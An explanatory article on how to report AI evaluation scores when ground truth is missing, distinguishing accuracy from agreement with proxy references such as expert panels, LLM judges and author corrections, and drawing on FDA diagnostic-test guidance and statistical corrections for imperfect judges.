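# Reporting AI evaluations without ground truth: naming the reference behind each number and using several imperfect tests

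## What evaluators compare answers with when the truth is unavailable

To score an AI system on a set of tasks, evaluators need something to compare its answers with. For a multiplication problem, anyone can work out the correct product. For many of the tasks people now give AI systems, such as summarising a literature, reviewing code or estimating the odds of an event, nobody has a list of correct answers. Evaluators then use a substitute, like a vote among experts or another model's verdict, and report the score as a percentage, just as they would for multiplication.

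*Ground truth* is the fact that the evaluator wants to compare an answer with. The *reference* is the set of answers or verdicts the evaluator actually used. A *proxy ground truth*, or proxy, is a reference that stands in for the truth and that people know or suspect is wrong in some cases. *Accuracy* is how often a system matches the truth, and *agreement* is how often it matches the reference.

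People in the field often blur the first two terms. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives two senses of "ground truth": information that objective evidence shows to be true, and the data set that developers treat as correct when they compute a tool's accuracy. The difference can matter in practice. The article describes an 11-month study of managers at a health care organisation who piloted five AI tools. All five came with impressive performance figures, but several did extremely poorly. Medicine uses a more modest term, *reference standard*, for the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present. Some conditions can be confirmed with certainty only by autopsy, so doctors judge new tests for them against the best test available for living patients.

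### The claim checker

Consider an invented case. A claim checker is an AI system that reads research reports and marks each factual claim as true or false. It has marked 1,000 claims, and nobody knows the truth of all of them. Three references are available:

- An expert panel has voted on every claim.
- An LLM judge, meaning a large language model that grades the output of another system, has given its own verdict on every claim.
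- The authors of the reports later publish corrections to some of their claims. An evaluator who uses these as the reference counts a corrected claim as false and every other claim as true.

If the checker and the panel give the same verdict on 870 of the 1,000 claims, their agreement is 87%. The checker's accuracy is unknown, because both may be wrong on some of the 870, and the checker may be right on some of the other 130. Comparing the same 1,000 answers with the judge and with the corrections would give two more percentages.

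### Constructs, reliability and validity

Many evaluations aim at something more abstract than the truth of a claim, such as reasoning or honesty. Social scientists call such a quality a *construct*, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. The evaluator has to choose tasks and a scoring rule and hope that the score tracks the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks (standardised test sets), describes the mathematics benchmark GSM8K in these terms. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the stored answer. Even if every stored answer is correct, the benchmark could still measure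 something else, such as how well a model remembers problems from its training.

*Validity* is how well a test measures what the evaluator meant to measure, and *reliability* is how consistently it gives the same result when repeated. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, attribute unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error. If the LLM judge calls the same false claim true on each of ten runs, it is perfectly reliable on that claim but wrong every time.

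Reliability is much easier to check than validity, since it takes only a second run and no knowledge of the truth. This may be why research on LLM judges has, as Chehbouni and colleagues observe, looked mostly at their consistency and much less at their validity. Evaluators who use human labels may also be tempted to check only whether the labels are consistent. When Bean and colleagues had two reviewers code the same 46 papers, the mean kappa was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Kappa measures how repeatable the coding was, and even a kappa of 1 would not show that the codes were right.

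### Why the truth may be missing

Sometimes the truth can be found, but only with a lot of expert work. AI agents with web search now write "deep research reports", long syntheses of many sources with hundreds of claims each, and a specialist may need hours to settle one difficult claim. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) spent more than 400 expert-hours labeling 944 such claims, about 25 minutes each on average. At that rate, one person would need ten or eleven working weeks to label the 1,000 claims in the invented example.

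In other cases the outcome has not happened yet. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses, among other cases, a pretrial risk tool that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Evaluators can later check the predictions for defendants whom the judge releases, but they can never check them for those kept in jail, partly on the basis of the tool's predictions, because those defendants had no chance to miss the date.

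The truth may also be a fact about the model's internal workings, such as whether a statement matches the model's own internal estimate or whether the model pursues an aim it does not disclose. With present methods, researchers can infer such facts only from indirect signs.

Some questions have no single right answer. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of measuring how much text that demeans social groups a system produces. Someone must first decide which groups and which kinds of phrase count, and reasonable people will decide differently. They point out that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally agreed labels to check a measurement against. This is common. Among the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition. More money or patience does not settle the disagreement,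 so the evaluator can only state the definition and measure against it.

### Kinds of proxy

Most of the benchmarks in that review, published at conferences between 2018 and 2024, score answers by exact matching with a stored answer key, so their scores are only as reliable as the person or model that wrote the key. Exact matching was at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of the benchmarks, compared with 17.1% for LLM judges and 13.0% for human ratings. Benchmark authors wrote items by hand in 43.3% of cases, reused data from earlier benchmarks in 42.6%, and generated items with language models in 31.2%.

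**Expert labels** substitute for what a competent person would conclude with unlimited time and all the evidence. Real experts have deadlines and narrow specialties, so they miss things. Experts with the same training tend to miss the same things, and these shared errors don't show up as disagreement.

**LLM judges** usually replace human graders, whose ratings are themselves a substitute for the truth. Chehbouni and colleagues report that judges often score by a different definition of a criterion than the one in their instructions, and that they conflate separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries with human ratings, is now a standard test of LLM judges, but the studies that use it give the judge differing definitions of fluency, and scales from 1–3 to 1–100 where the human raters used 1–5. This makes a judge's agreement with the human ratings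 hard to interpret, whether it is high or low.

**Executable tests** are small programs that run code and check its output. Evaluators use them in place of judging whether the code does what its user needs. A test suite with too few cases can pass code that breaks on inputs nobody thought of, and an overly specific one can reject a correct solution that its author did not foresee.

**Crowd and market estimates**, such as the average of many forecasts or the price in a prediction market, stand in for the probability of an event that has not happened yet. They are unreliable when there are few participants or when all the participants rely on the same information. A system that has seen the price can also match it without any forecasting skill.

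**Planted traits** are behaviours or aims that researchers deliberately train into a model so that they know the right answer to a question about the model's internals. However, a planted trait may be easier to find than one that arose on its own.

Evaluators can check **internal consistency** when they have nothing outside the model to compare its answers with. They ask the same question in several forms, or ask for the probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is false, and look for contradictions. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but a model that makes the same mistake in every phrasing passes the test.

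**Later events** stand in for facts that were out of reach when the system answered. They come late, and they are missing wherever nobody looked or acted. Author corrections, the third reference for the claim checker, are one example. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 scientific papers with 91 errors. It includes only errors that the papers' own authors admitted, either by withdrawing the paper or in a reply on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. An admission is strong evidence that the error is real but much weaker evidence about the rest of the paper. SPOT nevertheless counts every other error that a model reports as a false alarm. By that rule, OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models at the time, had a precision of 6.1% (the share of its reported errors that matched an admitted one) and a recall of 21.1% (the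 share of admitted errors that it found). Son and colleagues think it highly unlikely that the models found genuine errors missing from the list, but they advise anyone who doubts that the list is complete to use recall, which seems safer.

Those scores are from 2025 and no longer current. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single model call would have caught more than half of the errors. This result is not directly comparable with the 21.1%, because it covers only 29 equation and proof errors in 26 papers, and its grader is more lenient than the original, accepting any description logically equivalent to the admitted error. o3 had already found 62.6% of equation and proof errors within four attempts.

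Corrections have two further defects as a reference. First, authors often don't explain clearly what was wrong. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started from 6,018 papers withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv because of critical errors, and only 2,190 of the withdrawal comments clearly specified the error. Second, a retraction does not show that a paper's claims are false. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) matched 12,651 retracted papers to a large corpus of scientific text. The retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of these papers and plagiarism for 11%, and plagiarised claims may be true.

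### How often experts are right

Expert labels carry the most authority of these proxies, but evaluators seldom test them and usually check only whether the experts agree with each other. Huang and colleagues (Duke University, Amazon and Boston University) tested expert labels directly by mixing claims with known answers into the experts' work.

The researchers recruited PhD students from fields such as control theory and public health, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed publication in their area. Each student wrote six research questions from their own specialty. Three AI research systems wrote reports answering the questions, and each student chose the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The researchers then sampled 40 claims per report, favouring important and doubtful claims. About a quarter of the items in each batch were hidden tests. To make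 a false item, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and planted an error in it. In one, they swapped the two papers credited with two findings. In another, they changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. For true items, they chose narrow claims with an explicit citation, and a language model and then a person checked each claim against its source. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

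Without assistance, they judged 60.8% of the hidden items correctly, despite reporting high confidence. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the company's own account, attributes their errors to the demands of the task (long reading, evidence scattered over several documents, sustained attention) rather than a lack of expertise. This is believable given how the team recruited.

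Of the 143 hidden items in the test set, 120 were false, so a student who marked everything false would have scored 84%. The 60.8% therefore mostly measures how often specialists overlook a planted error, not how often they err on ordinary claims, of which only 27% turned out to lack support. If, for illustration, the students had accepted 95% of the true items, they would have caught about 54% of the false ones. With the same two rates on the ordinary mix of claims, about 84% of their labels would be correct, well above 60.8%, but nearly half of the false claims would still pass as true.

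In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators from even a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raises agreement without improving the labels. So instead of relying on more experts per claim, they let the labels change. When an AI checker disagrees with a label, it has to supply evidence. An expert compares this evidence with the reasoning behind the existing label and chooses the label with the stronger case. The checker receives a score only after this decision. With the students as auditors, accuracy on the hidden items rose to 80.4% after the first round, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

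A breakdown of verdicts before and after an audit suggests that rereading the same claims did not contribute to the gain. Students replaced a wrong verdict with the checker's correct one on 22.4% of the hidden items, and a correct verdict with the checker's wrong one on 2.8%. On the 11.2% of items where student and checker were both wrong, no student found the mistake on a second look, though these may have been the hardest items. An audit of disagreements cannot catch these errors because the student and checker agreed.

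The revised labels are a better reference than the original ones but less independent. The team's checker, DeepFact-Eval, scores 83.4% on the resulting benchmark when it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. This version was also the challenger in the second audit round, so the 83.4% measures agreement with labels that experts had revised partly using its evidence.

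## Stating what each number was measured against

In medicine, a company that wants to sell a new diagnostic test has to show how well it works, but often it can only compare the test with another that also makes mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews such tests before they go on sale, explains how to report the comparison in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The guidance covers tests with two possible results, positive and negative, and is not legally binding. Under it, a company should use the term "accuracy" only if it compared its test with a reference standard, and "agreement" otherwise.

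### The FDA's four cases

If a reference standard is available, the company should compare the new test with it in people who represent the patients the test is for. The company then reports *sensitivity*, the share of people with the condition who test positive, and *specificity*, the share of people without it who test negative. AI evaluators have a reference standard when they grade multiplication problems.

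When a reference standard exists but is impractical to use on everyone, the FDA recommends running the new test and a more convenient comparison test on all patients, and the reference standard on only some of them. These could be, for example, every patient on whom the two tests disagree and a random sample of those on whom they agree. AI evaluators are often in this position too, because specialists could settle many claims if someone paid for their time.

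The estimates then need an adjustment for uneven sampling. The claim checker and the expert panel disagree on 130 of the 1,000 claims and agree on 870. Suppose that specialists with ample time settle all 130 disagreements, along with 100 claims chosen at random from the 870, and find that the checker was right on 70 of the 130 and 95 of the 100. Pooling the two groups gives 165 out of 230, or 72%. This is far too low, because disagreements make up more than half of the claims the specialists reviewed but only 13% of all claims. Each of the 100 sampled agreements represents 8.7 claims, so a better estimate of the number the checker got right is 70 plus 95% of 870, which is about 90% of the 1,000.

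Where no reference standard exists, the company may be able to construct one. A panel of experts can choose clinical criteria, or a combination of tests, to determine who counts as having the condition. For example, doctors diagnose infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* by combining culture, histology and a urease test. The FDA recommends that the panel create the standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen, and that the new test's label describe the standard.

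An AI evaluator could do the same by defining a false claim in advance, for example as one that two specialists, working separately, both find to be contradicted by the cited source. The revised labels in the study by Huang and colleagues would not meet the FDA's condition as a reference for the team's own checker, because experts revised them partly based on that checker's evidence.

If nobody can construct a standard either, the company can compare its test with another available test. The arithmetic is the same, but the FDA wants the results called *positive percent agreement* instead of sensitivity and *negative percent agreement* instead of specificity. The company should also publish the full table of results, confidence intervals, and a description of the comparison test and how it was run. A score against an LLM judge or an expert vote is usually this kind of comparison.

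### The same numbers under two names

The FDA's worked example has 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition according to a reference standard.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 44 | 1 | 45 |
| New test negative | 7 | 168 | 175 |
| Total | 51 | 169 | 220 |

The sensitivity is 44/51, or 86.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.3% to 93.2%. The specificity is 168/169, or 99.4%, with an interval from 96.7% to 99.9%.

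Now suppose the two columns came from a less accurate test instead. The calculation still gives 86.3% and 99.4%, but the first figure now means only that the new test was positive for 86.3% of the people who tested positive on the other test. We don't know how many of those people are ill.

The percentage agreement on positives also depends on which test is the reference. Of the 51 people who test positive on the lesser test, 44 (86.3%) also test positive on the new test. Of the 45 who test positive on the new test, the same 44 (97.8%) also test positive on the lesser test. Either percentage could be reported as the two tests' agreement on positives, so the FDA recommends that the company state which calculation it made.

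In another example, the FDA compares the new test with an imperfect comparator on the same 220 people. The new test is positive for 40 of the 44 people who test positive on the comparator (90.9%) and negative for 171 of the 176 who test negative on it (97.2%). The positive agreement is higher than the new test's true sensitivity of 86.3%. This is possible because the comparator misses 11 of the 51 people with the condition, and the new test misses six of those 11, which count as agreements. Both tests are also positive for the same healthy person. They agree on 211 people but are both wrong about seven of them, and re-checking only the nine people on whom they disagree would not reveal those seven errors.

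The overall share of people on whom two tests agree leaves out even more, and the FDA discourages reporting it on its own. In each of two FDA example tables, a new test agrees with the comparator on 552 of 572 people (96.5%). But in one table the new test is positive for 40 of the 59 people who test positive on the comparator (67.8%), and in the other for 40 of 41 (97.6%).

*Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output* (Biswas, 2016), a paper from the FDA's device centre, gives an extreme example of how a test's accuracy depends on how common the condition is. If 5% of people have the condition, a test that calls everyone negative is right 95% of the time. Kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, also depends on how common the condition is. Biswas calculates that a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a kappa of 0.40 when 10% of people have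 the condition and 0.71 when 60% do.

### The fields of a single reported number

The claim checker's 87% agreement with the panel is an overall figure of this kind. Suppose the developer advertises the checker as "86% accurate". This number is based on the panel's votes on the 1,000 claims. The panel marked 200 claims false, and the checker also marked 172 of those (86%) false. The panel marked the other 800 true, and the checker agreed on 698 of them.

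The figure is much lower when calculated in the other direction. The checker marked 274 claims false, and the panel had marked only 172 of them false, or 63%. Someone who reads "86% accurate" would probably expect the experts to agree more often than that when the checker marks a claim false.

A reader needs seven pieces of information to interpret the number. The table fills them in for the claim checker, with invented details.

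| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the claim checker |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | What is the number meant to measure? | Ability to detect false factual claims in research reports |
| Reference | What did the evaluator compare the answers with? | The majority verdict of an expert panel on each claim |
| Producer | Who or what made the reference, and how? | Three specialists in the reports' fields, who had the cited sources |
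| Known error rate | How often is the reference wrong? | On 60 hidden claims with known answers, the panel caught 22 of 30 false ones and accepted 29 of 30 true ones |
| Items | Which cases does the number cover? | 1,000 claims from 25 reports, with no exclusions; the 86% covers the 200 that the panel marked false |
| Independence | Could the system have influenced the reference, or the reverse? | The panel voted before the checker ran, and the checker had no access to the votes |
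| Uncertainty | How much could the number vary by chance? | 95% interval from 80.5% to 90.1%, treating claims as independent |

With these entries, the developer can replace "the claim checker is 86% accurate" with something like this:

The claim checker's accuracy is unknown, but its verdicts were compared with those of a panel of three specialists, who voted independently of it. The checker agreed with the panel on 172 of the 200 claims the panel marked false (86%; 95% interval 80.5% to 90.1%) and on 698 of the 800 the panel marked true (87%). In a separate check, the checker caught 22 of 30 planted false claims and accepted 29 of 30 true ones.

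The error rate of the reference probably matters most. Biswas notes that high agreement with an established device is informative only if that device is already known to perform acceptably. The entry gives two rates because a panel can be good at accepting true claims and poor at catching false ones. The rates should also come from the same kind of judgement as the score. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, found that LLM judges' ratings correlate with human ratings of overall quality, but that the correlation drops sharply on specific criteria such as fluency. A judge that passed a check on overall quality may therefore be a bad reference for fluency.

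The choice of items can change the number even if the system and its reference stay the same. In the example with the imperfect comparator, 23% of the 220 people have the condition. The FDA recalculates the figures with four times as many healthy people, which lowers the share with the condition to 7%. Neither test changes, but the positive agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8% because false alarms now make up more of the comparator's positives. The claim checker's 86% could also drop on a set of reports with fewer false claims.

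Excluding answers can also change the figure. Suppose the checker had answered "unclear" on 20 of the 200 claims the panel marked false, and marked 172 of the other 180 false. If the developer dropped the unclear answers, the figure would rise to 96%. One option the FDA offers is to report two results, counting the unclear answers first as positive and then as negative. Here that would give 96% and 86%.

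The confidence interval covers only the chance variation in which claims were sampled. It doesn't account for the panel's mistakes, and collecting more claims would narrow the interval without removing those mistakes. The interval is probably also too narrow, because the FDA's simple formulas assume one specimen per patient, whereas the 1,000 claims come from only 25 reports, and claims in the same report often rest on the same sources. The developer should also state whether the interval is for these claims only or for similar claims in general. The report AI 800-3, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions and its accuracy on similar questions in general.

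### When the score and its reference share evidence

Independence is the field evaluators can most easily get wrong without noticing. The FDA warns against comparing a new test with a procedure that uses the new test's result, because this tends to inflate agreement. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) studies a less obvious problem, in which a score and its reference draw on the same piece of text.

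Weon and Kang's first example is a score meant to detect when one language model refuses a request and another does not. Developers use signals like this to decide, for instance, which requests to send to a stronger model. The score measures how much the first 50 characters of the two responses differ. Its reference is a keyword rule that searches the same 50 characters for refusal phrases. Weon and Kang measured the match by AUC, the probability that the score ranks a random case of disagreement above a random case without one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.985 against the keyword rule, but 0.592 against the verdicts of a judge that read the complete responses.

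The models' stock openings may explain why. When asked for the best way to steal a car, both models refused, according to the judge. One began with a phrase about its thinking process, and the other by saying that it could not provide instructions. The openings looked very different and only the second contained a refusal phrase, so the score and the keyword rule both indicated a disagreement that didn't exist. Of the 13 response pairs that the keyword rule flagged, 11 had this pattern.

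Weon and Kang caution that people dispute what counts as a refusal, and that their verdict on this example does not hold up in a label-sensitivity analysis. They therefore ran a more controlled test on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, where the construct was answer correctness. They changed only the length of the text that the score and the proxy shared. At 50 characters, the AUC against the proxy was 0.184 higher than the AUC against correctness. At 120 characters or more, the gap was at most 0.045. Someone who saw only the agreement with the proxy would have picked the 50-character version, although it distinguished correct from incorrect answers no better than chance.

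Weon and Kang's recommendations add a practical requirement to the independence field. They want authors to state which part of the text each label comes from, report agreement with the construct alongside agreement with the proxy, and release the models' responses so that others can repeat the comparison on different text. None of the studies they sampled on routing requests between models had released those responses.

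### What current standards ask for

*Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run automatically graded tests, and it covers several of the seven fields. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It recommends that evaluators define the construct precisely and in advance, acknowledge what it leaves out, document how each benchmark grades responses, and report standard errors or intervals. If an LLM judge does the grading, they should compare its verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. The Network also suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to correct an estimate based mostly on automatic ones. This resembles the adjustment in the example with 230 checked claims.

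However, the Network does not ask evaluators to find out how often the human judgements are wrong, even though the specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues missed many planted errors. It also leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so it has no counterpart to the FDA's rule on when to speak of accuracy, and an evaluator could follow all of its advice and still publish "86% accurate".

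The Network built on a US draft, NIST AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the NIST announcement that opened the draft for comment in January 2026, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. A separate NIST draft standard lists fields that public documentation should or could include, but it covers documentation for a whole model or dataset, not an individual score.

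The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter on validity. As the Network summarises it, the code requires model evaluations to be reproducible, to have results that carry over to real-world conditions, and to be internally valid, meaning that the result is not an artefact of a flawed set-up. Evaluators would seem to need to disclose the reference to demonstrate internal validity, but this is an inference from the requirement, not an explicit duty.

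*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts STARD, the reporting initiative that gave the FDA its definition of a reference standard, for medical AI. STARD and its adaptations cover studies of diagnostic accuracy, which here means agreement with a reference standard, so they do not cover studies without one. They apply to an AI system that diagnoses disease from scans, but not to one that checks claims in research reports.

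### What evaluators report in practice

Published work falls short even of the voluntary advice. In Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they measured, 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measures it, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The main results don't include how many benchmarks state who wrote the answer key or how often it is wrong. Error rates for answer keys are probably even rarer than uncertainty estimates, because they take new expert work, while a confidence interval takes a few lines of code. The review covers papers from leading conferences and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which may be better or worse.

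Bean and colleagues propose a checklist that would help only partly. They ask authors to verify the quality of all test items, validate any software that extracts answers from a model's output, and describe the demographics of human raters. They do not ask for the error rate of the stored answers.

Yang and colleagues analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share using an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. In 2025, only 16% of papers explicitly checked a judge against human ratings. If this is a share of all that year's papers, as the wording suggests, about one in three papers that used a judge made the check.

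These counts also depend on a proxy, because language models read the papers. Yang and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of human annotators on a sample of 90 papers, and the two agreed 88.9% of the time on whether a paper had checked its judge. Stating the reference, the sample and the agreement rate lets readers see that the 16% is approximate.

### Whether naming an imperfect reference adds anything

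One could object that naming the reference makes a sentence longer but no more informative, because every reference is sometimes wrong, including those that medicine calls standards. The FDA acknowledges that some reference standards are known to be wrong for a non-negligible share of patients, and it says that opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine what counts as the best available method. The line between accuracy and agreement is therefore partly a convention. It is even less clear where to draw that line in AI evaluation, where no comparable community has settled which references count as standards.

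References are wrong to very different degrees. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the students' labels were far more reliable after the audits than before. Agreeing with 83% of the original labels is therefore quite different from agreeing with 83% of the audited ones, though both could be reported as "83% accurate". The score that Weon and Kang examined looks almost perfect against the keyword rule but barely better than chance against the judge. A reader who does not know the reference cannot tell which case applies.

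The objection is stronger against evaluators who name the reference without giving its error rate. Readers who see "measured against expert consensus" learn little about how often the experts are wrong, and they may trust the number more than they should. If nobody has measured the error rate, the evaluator should write "unknown" so that readers know not to treat a low score as proof of a bad system. The FDA notes that a new test can agree poorly with its comparator because it is worse or because it is better, and no statistical method can determine which from the comparison alone.

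## How errors in the reference change the score

Errors in a reference can raise or lower a score. The effect depends on how often the reference is wrong and whether it is wrong about the same items as the system.

For a yes/no task like the claim checker's, the calculation is short. Let *a* be the checker's accuracy and *q* the panel's. The two give the same verdict when both are right and also when both are wrong, since with only two possible verdicts, two wrong ones must match. Suppose their errors are independent, so that the checker is no more likely to make a mistake on claims the panel gets wrong than on any others. Both are then right on a share *aq* of the claims and both wrong on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*), so:

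agreement = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

If the panel is right 90% of the time, a checker that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the panel's, agrees with it on 86% of claims (85.5% where both are right and 0.5% where both are wrong). A perfect checker would score only 90%. Gaps between systems also shrink, because each ten points of accuracy add only eight points of agreement. On tasks with many possible answers, two wrong answers usually differ, so the checker and panel almost never agree on a wrong answer.

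A checker's errors are often not independent of the panel's. Suppose a developer trains a second checker on the panel's past verdicts, and it learns to make exactly the panel's mistakes. It is right on 90% of claims, fewer than the first checker, but it agrees with the panel on all of them, so ranking the two by agreement puts it 14 points ahead.

An evaluator can infer little about accuracy from a single agreement figure unless the checker's errors are independent of the panel's. The claim checker agreed with the panel on 870 of 1,000 claims. If the panel is right on 900 claims and the errors are independent, the formula gives the checker an accuracy of about 96%. But if all 100 of the panel's mistakes are among the 870 agreements, the checker is wrong on those 100 claims and on all 130 disagreements, so its accuracy is 77%. If all the panel's mistakes are instead among the disagreements,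 the checker is wrong on only 30 claims, and its accuracy is 97%. An evaluator can narrow this range by using claims with known answers to test whether the checker errs more often where the panel errs.

### Correcting for a judge's error rates

A single accuracy figure for the reference is often too coarse, because many judges are better at recognising correct answers than at catching wrong ones. For an LLM judge that passes or fails responses, sensitivity is the share of correct responses it passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect responses it fails. The pass rate it produces combines the correct responses it passes with the incorrect ones it lets through:

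observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 passes 70% of a system's responses. The true pass rate is 66.7% if the judge's specificity is 0.80, and 54.5% if it is 0.60.

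A judge's errors can raise or lower a system's score. Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This judge passes 48% of responses from a system that is right 30% of the time, but only 84% from one that is right 90% of the time. The uncorrected score is right only for a system with a true accuracy of 75%, and is too high for weaker systems and too low for stronger ones.

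The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes correct and incorrect responses equally often. When J is small, the correction magnifies any error in the numbers that go into it.

### Estimating the error rates from trusted labels

To learn a judge's error rates, evaluators need a calibration set, which is a sample of responses that both trusted people and the judge have graded. They count how many of the correct responses the judge passed and how many of the incorrect ones it failed.

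These counts are estimates, so the reported interval should include their uncertainty. Suppose the calibration set has 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses and the judge has graded a very large test set. Under the variance formula Lee and colleagues use, the 66.7% in the example above has a margin of about 5 points either way, and the 54.5% has a margin of about 9. In their simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration labels, intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true accuracy, except when it was at one of a few values. The intervals from their method contained it about 95% of the time.

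To reduce uncertainty with the same number of labels, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten correct and ten incorrect responses, then using most of the remaining labels on whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

Someone with 200 trusted labels could also skip the judge and average the labels, which is often the better choice. If a judge is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect responses, the condition that Lee and colleagues derive implies that it must be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected estimate has lower variance than the plain average. Even then, the corrected estimate has lower variance only for systems whose accuracy is close to 50%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini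 was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### What prediction-powered inference adds

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels to estimate the judge's error and correct its score. Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 responses. Specialists label a random sample of 200 and pass 66%, while the judge passes 71% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is five points too high on this sample, so the estimate for all 10,000 is 70 minus 5, or 65%.

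The method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and it also works for ratings on a scale. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) groups it with methods that use a judge's verdicts as an extra signal without modelling the judge's reliability. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) characterises the conditions under which estimators of this type have strictly lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

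A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = specialists' pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all responses − judge's pass rate on the sample)

With λ = 1, the estimate is 66 + (70 − 71) = 65%, as before. With λ = 0, it is the specialists' 66%, without using the judge. PPI++ sets λ to minimise the variance, so if the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the specialists. With a poor judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction would divide by a number close to zero.

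Prediction-powered inference is reliable only if the labelled responses resemble the rest. Suppose the earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, has calibration labels from an older, harder batch of questions on which only 25% of responses were correct. The judge passed 45% of that batch, 20 points too many. On a new batch where 50% of responses are correct, it passes 60%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 20 points and gives 40%, which is 10 points too low. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the right answer, 50%, because the judge's error rates did not change between batches. Lee and colleagues chose it for this reason.

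But those error rates can change too, for example if new responses contain subtler mistakes. The safest option is to draw the calibration responses at random from the test set, so that both methods' assumptions hold.

### How often judges err, with and without the answer key

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured judge errors on questions about perovskite solar cells, which use a family of crystalline materials to absorb light. A typical question asks for the median efficiency of one type of cell or the number of papers that meet some condition. Han and colleagues computed the answers to 755 such questions from a database of 45,441 device records.

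Six systems built on the model Qwen3-14B answered every question, producing 4,530 answers. One system answered from memory, four searched the text of papers in different ways, and one could also query the database. Three judges then graded the answers under three conditions: with the answer key, with the material the system had retrieved, or with only the question and answer. According to the key, 20.4% of the answers were correct.

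| Judge | Material supplied | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Resulting accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| | Question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| | Question and answer only | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
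| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| | Question and answer only | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 graded almost perfectly with the key and much worse without it. Retrieved passages hardly helped, probably because a judge can't check a median over hundreds of papers with at most eight passages. But the judge also did poorly on questions about facts from a single paper. Without the key, it accepted 35% of the wrong answers to these questions, or 30% when it had retrieved passages. A paper may report efficiencies for several devices, and a judge that sees a plausible figure often can't tell whether it belongs to the device in the question.

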